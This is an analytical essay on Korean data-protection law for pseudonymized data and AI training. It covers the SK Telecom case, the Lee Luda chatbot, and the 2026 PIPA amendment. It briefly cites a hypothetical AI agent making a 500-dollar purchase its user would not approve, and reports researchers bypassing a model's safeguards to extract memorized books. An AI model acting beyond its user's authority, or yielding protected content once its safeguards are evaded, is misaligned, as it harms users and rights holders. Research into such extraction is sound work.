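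There is a good case for counting this kind of work as research. The Korean definition closely follows a recital in the GDPR, which calls for a broad reading of research and gives much the same examples. Companies develop most new drugs and test most new cars, and a rule that depended on publication would favour a university over a company doing the same analysis. Publication also does little to protect the people in the dataset. Their risk depends on who holds the data and how well the controller has disguised their identities, and publishing very detailed results could even make them easier to re-identify.

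Park cites several European bodies that tend toward the opposite view. The European Data Protection Supervisor reserves the special rules for research that aims to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing rather than mainly to serve private interests. The Swedish Ethical Review Authority considers whether the public will be able to see the results. The European Data Protection Board expects a project to follow the methods and ethical standards of its field. None of them makes publication a strict condition.

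Their concern is fairness. People give up control over their data because society is supposed to gain from it, but if the company keeps everything it learns, they have mostly helped it build a product. An article in a Korean law journal, *가명정보의 법적 쟁점과 법익 형량에 관한 검토* (2025), suggests weighing whether companies share the value they create from the data, which would address the same concern without exposing trade secrets.

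Open Net's demand is probably too strict, since it would exclude a lot of useful work, but the present definition excludes very little. PIPA already requires controllers to mention their use of pseudonymized data in their privacy policies. Requiring a short public description of each project would be a modest extension and would let outsiders judge whether the project was research at all.

### Five subscribers against SK Telecom

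Article 28-7 applies only to data that a controller has already pseudonymized, so a customer might try to object beforehand. In October 2020 several civic groups asked SK Telecom, a mobile phone company, whether it had pseudonymized its subscribers' data and whether subscribers could see the result. On 19 October one subscriber emailed the company and demanded that it not pseudonymize their data for research, statistics or archiving in future. The company refused eleven days later. In February 2021 five subscribers sued under Article 37, which lets people require a controller to stop processing their data.

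The subscribers who sued SKT won twice. On 19 January 2023 the Seoul Central District Court ordered the company not to pseudonymize their data. According to Kim Daehyun's *Court Rules "SKT to Stop Pseudonymizing Personal Data," Subscribers Win Lawsuit*, the court reasoned that objecting at the pseudonymization stage was in effect the only decision people could make about pseudonymized data. It distinguished pseudonymizing data from using the result, and held that Article 28-7 rules out objections only to the use.

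The Seoul High Court agreed on 20 December 2023 but narrowed the order to pseudonymization for use under Article 28-2, according to Asia Economy's *Court Orders "SKT Must Stop Using Pseudonymization for Personal Data"*. The change was sensible because the original order, as written, would also have stopped the company from pseudonymizing the five subscribers' records only to protect them.

On 18 July 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the ruling and sent the case back to the High Court. Its judgment, *2024다210554 처리정지* (2025), holds that pseudonymizing data is not "processing" that a person can stop under Article 37. The court noted that PIPA defines pseudonymization separately from processing. It also reasoned that pseudonymization lowers the risk of identification, whereas the kinds of processing listed in the act can endanger people's rights or privacy. Under Article 3, controllers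 should use anonymized or pseudonymized data where these would serve their purpose, and the court took this as a sign that the legislature saw pseudonymization as a safeguard. The court also cited the 2020 amendments' aim of encouraging the use of data in new industries such as AI.

*Open Net condemns Supreme Court's decision on pseudonymization and demands law reform* (2025) calls this "simply illogical". PIPA's definition of processing includes editing, destruction and "other similar activities", and Open Net argues that removing the identifying parts of a record partly destroys it.

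Open Net has the stronger textual argument. PIPA defines pseudonymization as processing personal information in a particular way, so the separate definition hardly shows that it isn't processing. The GDPR's definition likewise begins with "the processing of personal data". The court is right about the risk of the coding itself, but the subscribers were worried about what Article 28-2 would let the company do next. After the ruling, they cannot object before pseudonymization, because it does not count as processing, or afterwards, because Article 28-7 applies.

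### The case for the Supreme Court's result

The legal scholar Kim Hyun-kyung had criticised the lower courts in 2024, in *「개인정보 보호법」상 "가명처리"와 "개인정보 처리정지권" 해석의 합리화 방안 검토*, an article on how to interpret pseudonymization and the right to stop processing. Kim divides the use of data under Article 28-2 into five steps: the controller sets a purpose, selects the data and assesses the risk, pseudonymizes the data, checks the result, and uses the data. The last step requires the first four, so Kim thinks it makes no sense to allow objections to those four but bar objections to the last. Kim compares this to making people eat only boiled meat while forbidding them to use anything to boil it in.

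The argument is persuasive about what the legislature wanted, but it equates an exception for a few people with a ban. A company can use the data without asking everyone and still leave out those who object.

Kim Hyun-kyung has a better point, which is that the Korean right is stronger than its GDPR counterpart. People can use Article 37 without giving a reason. The controller must then take steps such as destroying the data, and if it keeps processing the data instead, it commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Under the GDPR, someone who objects to research must give reasons based on their own situation, and the objection fails if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest. These differences are a good reason to narrow Article 37. But the Supreme Court's ruling leaves subscribers with less than the GDPR normally gives people, because they no longer have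 a right to stop the pseudonymization even if they have a very good reason.

Kim also offers another way to reach the same result. Article 37 lets a controller refuse a request when a statute makes special provision for the processing, and Kim argues that Article 28-2 does so. The lower court rejected this reading because Article 28-2 mentions only the use of pseudonymized data, not their creation. Kim's reading seems preferable to the Supreme Court's because it doesn't depend on the claim that altering a person's data is not processing them.

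Park's argument about patients withdrawing from research databases also creates a problem for the subscribers. Open Net answers that the right should give way if using it would make the research difficult. But one withdrawal almost never does that. The harm comes from thousands of withdrawals, so a regulator who considered each request separately would nearly always side with the person leaving. To apply Open Net's test, the regulator would have to consider how many others were likely to withdraw too.

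### The constitutional challenge and the bill

A broader challenge to the amendments had failed before the Supreme Court ruled. Civic groups had argued that the amendments violated the constitutional right to control one's personal information, and in 2021 the Constitutional Court's own research institute suggested that the groups might be right. The court still upheld the amendments in October 2023, as Takagi and Hyun (2024) recount in *Implications of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Legislation*. Open Net says it filed a challenge too. The court's decisions dealt with complaints against all three articles, so a constitutional challenge no longer looks viable.

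In the passages that Kim Hyun-kyung quotes, the court called the public benefit of research and statistics significant and the burden on individuals limited. It also thought that a controller could not in practice answer requests about pseudonymized data, because it would not know which record belonged to whom. Answering them would require each controller to include the keys whenever it passed the data to another, and pseudonymization would then protect people much less.

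That is a difficulty for a laboratory that receives coded records from a hospital, but much less so for the hospital, which may still have the key. PIPA requires controllers to store the key separately but does not require them to destroy it. For a controller like the hospital, the main obstacle to answering a request is the ban in Article 28-5.

Open Net prepared a bill with the lawmaker Min Byung-duk to change the law. In a September 2025 talk, reported in *Open Net talks about importance of legal environment for Korea's AI development* (2025), Park said that Open Net had submitted a bill two years earlier to create a GDPR-style exception to the re-identification ban, with "no luck so far". A bill from 2023 would have lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024, unless someone reintroduced it. A committee approved Min's separate bill on personal data in AI development in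 May 2026, according to Shin & Kim's *「개인정보 보호법」 개정안 국회 정무위원회 통과* (2026).

Any successful bill would have to change both articles. If the National Assembly repealed Article 28-7 alone, controllers would have to give people access to their data but could do so only by breaking Article 28-5. If it relaxed only Article 28-5, controllers could identify people but would have no duty to do so.

The three sets of rules would treat the following cases differently:

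| Case | PIPA today | GDPR | Open Net's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research dataset | No consent needed. Access, correction and the right to stop processing do not apply. | Research can go ahead without new consent. National law may limit rights that would seriously impair it. | No consent needed. People keep any right that does not hamper the research. |
| Mere storage in coded form | Rights apply, though they did not under the 2020 text. | Rights apply, with an exception for controllers that cannot identify the person. | Rights apply. |
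| A request made before pseudonymization | The person cannot stop it. | The person may object for reasons specific to their situation, with some exceptions. | The person can stop it unless that would hamper the research. |

### Too strict and too weak

Park thinks the Korean rules are both too strict and too weak. They are too strict because they ban re-identifying the data for any reason. On its face, the ban would even stop a researcher who noticed signs of cancer in a coded scan from using the key to warn the patient. The rules are too weak because the ban also keeps people from exercising rights over their data. In a November 2025 talk reported by Open Net, Park explained that a controller cannot pick one person's data out of a pseudonymized pool without re-identifying that person, so it can neither show people their data nor stop using it.

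In the September talk, Park added that people therefore come to fear and oppose all pseudonymization, which leaves less data for everyone, including AI developers. The SK Telecom case fits the claim about fear and opposition, since the subscribers tried to prevent pseudonymization altogether. The district court agreed with them, partly because they would have no say later.

The claim that less data is available is harder to accept. Open Net's report of the talk gives no figures, and since the Supreme Court's ruling a subscriber's opposition no longer keeps their data out of a research dataset. Distrust could still reduce the supply if people gave companies less information or pressed for tighter laws, but this effect would be slower and less certain than the one Park describes.

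Open Net had noticed a related problem in 2020. The government saw the risk to people's rights, but instead of amending the act, it issued guidance that attached many conditions to pseudonymization. The GDPR encourages controllers to pseudonymize data as a security measure, because a thief learns less from coded records. Open Net argued that the Korean conditions discouraged controllers from pseudonymizing data, which left more identifiable data exposed to leaks.

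On 31 March 2026 the PIPC released revised guidelines on processing pseudonymized data. In *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use*, Kyoungsic Min calls pseudonymization a "regulatory gateway" in the Korean system these guidelines belong to. A European company that wants to train AI on personal data must first have a lawful basis, such as legitimate interest, which pseudonymization helps to support. In Korea, pseudonymization itself lets a company use the data for certain purposes without consent.

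Guidelines may well make it easier for companies to know when and how to pseudonymize data, which would partly address Open Net's complaint about excessive conditions. But they cannot create an exception to Article 28-5, restore the rights that Article 28-7 removes or add publication to the definition of research, because only the National Assembly can change the act. If Park is right about why people distrust pseudonymization, making it easier without restoring any of those rights will increase their opposition.

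## Personal data in AI training after the Lee Luda case

A company that trains an AI model on private messages is reusing data that people gave it for another purpose, which Westin called data surveillance. Scatter Lab, the developer of the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda (or Iruda), was the first AI company the PIPC punished for this.

Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analysed people's conversations on the messaging service KakaoTalk and gave them relationship advice. It then used these conversations to build Luda, a chatbot with the character of a 20-year-old student. Luda attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. In January 2021 users complained about racist, homophobic and ableist replies, and the PIPC opened an investigation.

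Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* reports that Scatter Lab trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users without trying to remove or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. On 28 April 2021, the PIPC found eight violations of PIPA and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, about 92,900 US dollars at the time.

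Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* also reports violations beyond the chatbot itself. Scatter Lab had collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent, processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and kept the data of people who had closed their accounts. It had also posted 1,431 sentences from messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with its AI models. The sentences still contained 22 first names and 34 place names, some as specific as a neighbourhood.

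### Consent and damages

The privacy policies of both apps mentioned "new service development", and Scatter Lab treated logging in as consent to them. The PIPC held that users could not have foreseen from those words that a chatbot would use their private messages. Park's analogy of a borrowed car leads to the same conclusion, because the users had lent their conversations for advice and the company needed new permission for any other use.

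A clearer consent form would not have protected the other person in each conversation. Users who submitted chats with a boyfriend or girlfriend also handed over their partner's words, and the partner may never have heard of the app. Park makes a similar point about facts that belong to two people, but uses it to argue for freer speech. Here the information was private, so shared ownership is a reason for more protection.

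Some of the people affected sued, and on 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ordered Scatter Lab to pay them damages. The company had argued that it had pseudonymized the messages well enough and that training the chatbot was "scientific research", which needs no consent under Article 28-2. The court rejected both arguments, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, which lists the case as under appeal. *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, July 2025) reports awards of 100,000 to 400,000 won per person.

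The PIPC's penalty comes to about 172 won for each of the 600,000 users. If each of them received even the smallest award, Scatter Lab would owe 60 billion won. But only those who sue get anything, and this judgment came more than four years after the PIPC's decision.

The ruling also suggests that the definition of research has some limits, which Open Net had doubted. The evidence is modest, though, because Scatter Lab had pseudonymized the messages so poorly that it might have lost under any definition.

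### Park's three phases

Park used Lee Luda as the main example in a talk in New Delhi on 16 February 2026, during the week of the India AI Impact Summit. Open Net's *Privacy regulation applied to AI training, inference, and feedback loop* (2026) reports Park's argument. Park divides an AI system's working life into training, *inference* (when the model answers a user) and feedback (when the developer uses people's reactions to improve the system).

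Park says that, in theory, training should not violate anyone's privacy, because the developer breaks the data into small pieces called *tokens* and the model keeps only the relationships between them. For example, it might keep the link between pointy ears and the word "cat", but no particular photograph. The exception is *overfitting*, where a model learns individual examples too closely. Park imagines a model that has seen so many pictures of Harry Potter that it produces him whenever someone asks for a student wizard. Park believes Luda gave out real people's addresses because of overfitting, and wants developers to anonymize all training data.

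Park also calls AI an averaging tool with "zero creativity". That description is out of date, but the privacy argument doesn't need it.

At the inference phase, the main question is how long a company may keep what users type. Park wants users to control this, partly for convenience, since people hate it when Google Maps keeps going back to an old location. Park regards this as an older problem that courts have begun to solve in cases about targeted advertising. In 2025 a Korean court held Google and Meta responsible for using data about people's activity on other companies' websites without informed consent, the practice for which the PIPC had penalised them in 2022. Because targeted advertising affects only what the same user sees later, Park concludes that a company can violate someone's privacy by using their data on them later, even if it never shows the data to anyone else.

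Park calls this ruling the first of its kind in the world, which is doubtful. In July 2023 the CJEU had already held, in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority, that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest to justify personalised advertising without users' consent. The advertising cases are about consent, so they give little guidance on how long a company may keep a prompt once the user has agreed.

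The feedback phase worries Park more, because one user's session can affect what other users see. Park imagines a modified Luda that retrains in real time on users' reactions. If one user mentions an illness, Luda might tell the next user about it. Park wants developers to filter out anything that identifies a person before reusing a session for training. In this example, the filter would have to work too quickly for a person to check the results.

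Park thinks strong data protection law can deal with all of this by requiring anonymization in the training and feedback phases and limiting how long companies keep prompts. Park would also spread access to data and models through open data, open-source AI and *data portability*, which lets people take their data from one service to another. Park argues that leaks through feedback become more likely when a huge number of people use the same few models.

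More competition might reduce the damage from any one leak, but openness creates a privacy risk that Park does not discuss. Scatter Lab openly released AI models on GitHub, and the names in that post were among the PIPC's eight findings. A company can correct a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

Park separately proposes that review boards like those in bioethics decide whether developers may build AI with "independent volition" and the ability to act on it. As an example of the risk, Park describes an AI agent that makes a 500-dollar purchase its user would not have approved, and says this is possibly a privacy problem if privacy means informational self-determination. It looks more like a consumer law problem. An agent that books a hotel raises a more obvious privacy question because it has to pass its user's details to other companies, which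 a limit on keeping prompts would not prevent.

### Where Luda's addresses came from

The PIPC's findings point to a simpler cause than overfitting. Scatter Lab had not only trained the model but also put about 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database of replies. When someone wrote to Luda, the system chose one of those messages and sent it. *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Kyuhong Park, 2021), a lawyer's note on the decision, describes the same process.

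Luda's replies were therefore copies of real messages. If a woman had sent her boyfriend her address and that message was in the database, Luda could send it to a stranger even if the model had memorized nothing. Training would affect only which message it chose. None of the published findings traces a particular leaked address back to the database, so overfitting may have played some part, but retrieval is a much more likely explanation.

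The difference affects the remedy because a developer can delete a message from a database in moments, whereas removing it from a trained model is very difficult. A rule that covered only training data would also have missed the database, so K.S. Park's demand for anonymization should apply to any store of text from which a system draws its answers. The problem remains because many current chatbots look up documents while answering.

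### What a model remembers

K.S. Park's general account of training also needs correcting. Splitting a sentence into tokens doesn't hide what it says, because anyone can put the tokens back together. An address is itself a relationship between tokens, so a model that has learned firmly enough which number follows which street name has learned the address.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data. Some of the passages they recovered had appeared in only one document, so a model can memorize text that isn't repeated across documents.

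Later work found far more memorization in some cases. Cooper and colleagues, in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of the first Harry Potter book, though most of the models they tested had not memorized most books. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), also recovered long passages from commercial models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes reproduced whole books nearly word for word after the researchers bypassed its safeguards.

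Given these results, a developer can't assume that a model has kept only general patterns from its training data. But the results don't mean that a model will reproduce most of the private messages in that data, because private messages, unlike famous novels, usually don't appear all over the internet.

Memorization also weakens the right to erasure, since deleting a person's messages from the dataset leaves the trained model unchanged. Retraining the model without them would work but is expensive. Researchers have developed cheaper "unlearning" methods that adjust the finished model, with mixed results. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested methods designed to keep the model useful and found that models retained on average 21 percent of what they were supposed to forget. The figure rose to 83 percent when the researchers compressed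 the models, which is a common way to make them cheaper to run. This strongly supports K.S. Park's preference for cleaning the data before training.

### Can anyone anonymize a conversation?

A company can remove the names from a table of customers by deleting one column, but identifying details can appear anywhere in a conversation. "My sister teaches the oboe at the school behind the fire station" contains no name, address or number, but anyone in the town could work out who she is.

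Kyuhong Park thinks it is very hard in practice to find and remove all the personal data in free text. He would not punish companies for missing some of it unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence, but he adds that companies will struggle to know how thorough they must be. In February 2024 the PIPC issued standards for pseudonymizing text, images, audio and video. Shin & Kim explain that a controller must judge which details could identify someone, given its purpose, its working environment and the sensitivity of the data, then choose a reasonable method. This approach is sensible, but companies will still face much of the same uncertainty about how thorough to be.

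Personal details are also difficult to remove from formal documents. Choi, Kim and Chung (2026), in *K-LegalDeID*, built a dataset for testing software that removes them from Korean court judgments, where they are common. Private chats are messier than judgments, and there are many more of them. If a filter missed an identifying detail in one of every million sentences, 9,400 of Scatter Lab's 9.4 billion sentences would still contain one.

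Software can remove most names, phone numbers and addresses, and Scatter Lab's failure even to try was inexcusable. But the resulting data often falls short of PIPA's standard for anonymized data and is closer to pseudonymized data. K.S. Park's demand would rule out training on most private conversations if it means anonymization in that strict sense, but developers can meet it if it means only removing the obvious identifiers.

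### Copyright and the supply of data

In September 2025, a few months before the New Delhi talk, Park argued in a talk reported by Open Net Korea that Korean law gave AI developers too little data. Park said the ban on re-identification, the "mechanistic" use of data protection law and the abuse of intellectual property law could all frustrate the government's plan to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

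Park relies on two copyright doctrines. Under *exhaustion*, a copyright owner who has been paid for a copy of a book cannot charge again when someone reads or resells that copy. Park argues that AI developers need this principle because they cannot pay every time a machine reads something. Under the *idea-expression dichotomy*, copyright protects an author's wording but not the ideas or facts it expresses, so Park thinks AI should be free to extract them.

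Exhaustion is a weak basis for the argument because it covers what people do with a copy they bought, and training normally makes new copies. The distinction between ideas and expression is more useful, but it depends on the same claim as Park's account of privacy, that a model keeps patterns and discards the original. That claim doesn't hold for a model that can recite most of a novel, because the model has kept the expression as well.

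Park came closer to acknowledging this in an October 2025 talk, reported in Open Net's *Data governance for open data* (2025), noting that AI can generate expression that sometimes resembles the original work. Park added that Europe and the United States are still deciding whether a machine's reading should trigger copyright. Park's solution is to pay artists through a separate right. In Spain and about 20 other countries, artists have a right to a small payment each time someone publicly exploits their work, and they cannot sell or waive that right. Open Net has promoted a similar bill in Korea. This would help artists who sold their copyright too cheaply, but AI developers would owe them payment only if training a model counted as public exploitation, and Park doesn't explain whether it would.

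The evidence that these laws are holding Korean AI back is also weak. Park said in the September talk that companies had twice declined to bid for the government's National AI Data Center, but the reasons were the center's location outside the capital region and its pricing rules.

### Training on original data

On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly amended PIPA to let companies develop AI with original personal data, including names, faces and voices, if the PIPC approves. The amendment addresses the shortage of training data in a way that conflicts with Park's call for anonymization. It became law on 8 September and takes effect on 9 March 2027, according to 장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행…기업들, 데이터 관리체계 손질해야*.

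PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) gives the reasons for the amendment. Pseudonymizing or anonymizing personal data, the usual alternative to getting new consent, could make the data less useful for AI. A temporary scheme already let some developers use original video and voice data, for example to build delivery robots or detect phone scams, but its approvals lasted only two to four years.

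The new route covers only data that the company collected lawfully. BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026) lists three conditions, all of which a company must meet:

- It would be difficult to develop the technology with anonymized or pseudonymized data.
- The company has the safeguards that a presidential decree will specify.
- The project serves the public interest, protects people's interests or promotes some social benefit, and the risk of unjustifiably harming anyone's interests is manifestly low.

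The PIPC then decides which of PIPA's protections to lift for that project, which may include the limits on new uses, the duty to tell people where the company got their data, and the restrictions on sensitive data. The company must describe the use in its privacy policy, and the PIPC must publish the applicant's name and the main points it reviewed. Riskier projects also need a prior risk assessment. The PIPC must stop the processing if the company breaks a condition or, without good reason, fails to start within six months. It can use a shorter procedure for projects similar to ones it has already approved.

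The PIPC published a draft of the decree on 23 November. It would require companies to appoint someone responsible for the data and destroy data they no longer need (박, 2026, *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야*). High-risk projects would also need strict control over who can see the data (박, 2026, *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열려… 개인정보위, 개정 시행령 입법 예고*).

Scatter Lab would probably have failed this test because it had no proper consent for much of the data it collected, and the risk of exposing intimate messages was not low. But a company with better records could apply to train a counselling chatbot for lonely people on similar conversations. It could plausibly claim a social benefit, and the difficulty of anonymizing free text would support its application.

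### The case against the amendment

Civic groups opposed the bill until shortly before the vote, according to *South Korea's AI personal-data carve-out faces pushback ahead of expected passage* (Lee, 2026). NewsTomato's *개인정보 침해 우려…'AI 예외주의' 반대 국민청원* (2026) describes a public petition against the bill and names People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, the lawyers' group Minbyun and the Digital Justice Network among the bill's opponents. They argued that it violated the constitutional right to control one's personal information and abandoned the rule that companies should use data only for the purpose for which they collected it. They also feared that other industries would ask for the same exemption.

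The Digital Justice Network complained that companies would have no duty to notify people before or after using their data. Entries in privacy policies and the PIPC's published summaries are a kind of public notice, but few people will read them, and somebody who doesn't know a company is using their messages can't object.

In *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, Min (2026) instead criticizes the amendment for moving the decision from companies bound by enforceable limits to the regulator, and asks who will supervise the regulator. This concern seems justified, because "social benefit" is a very broad term and the PIPC is now expected both to support AI development and to protect people from it. Publishing the full reasons for each approval would help outsiders judge how the PIPC balances these two roles.

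Open Net does not appear to have taken a public position on the amendment. Park's own views give reasons both to oppose and to support it. In New Delhi, Park called for anonymizing all training data, with no exception for useful projects, while the amendment applies to cases where anonymization would spoil the data. Park could support the amendment on the grounds of data socialism, though approval under it does not oblige a company to share the data or the model with anyone else.

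### What about public web pages?

The amendment covers new uses of data that a company already holds. BKL says that collecting new data needs separate analysis, so the amendment doesn't settle whether developers may copy personal data from websites.

Park's exception for publicly available data suggests that an AI developer should be able to copy a lawfully public fact from a web page and train a model on it without consent, since the exception lets anyone learn and repeat such a fact. Private messages like those used to build Luda would remain protected. This is an inference, and Park does not state it in these talks.

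The PIPC draws a similar line between public and private data. Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회, 'AI 개발서비스를 위한 공개된 개인정보 처리 안내서' 배포* (2024) explains that the commission's guide to public data in AI development covers websites, blogs, Wikipedia, publications and information that must be disclosed by law, but not private conversations. Developers may use the public material, but they still need a legal ground and safeguards, neither of which Park's exception would require.

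The inference is hard to reconcile with the demand to anonymize all training data. Taken literally, that demand would remove "K.S. Park is a professor", although under Park's theory everyone should be free to repeat it. Park could resolve this by limiting the demand to confidential data, but compilation would remain a problem, because a model trained on millions of public pages can assemble scattered facts about a private person in answer to a single question.
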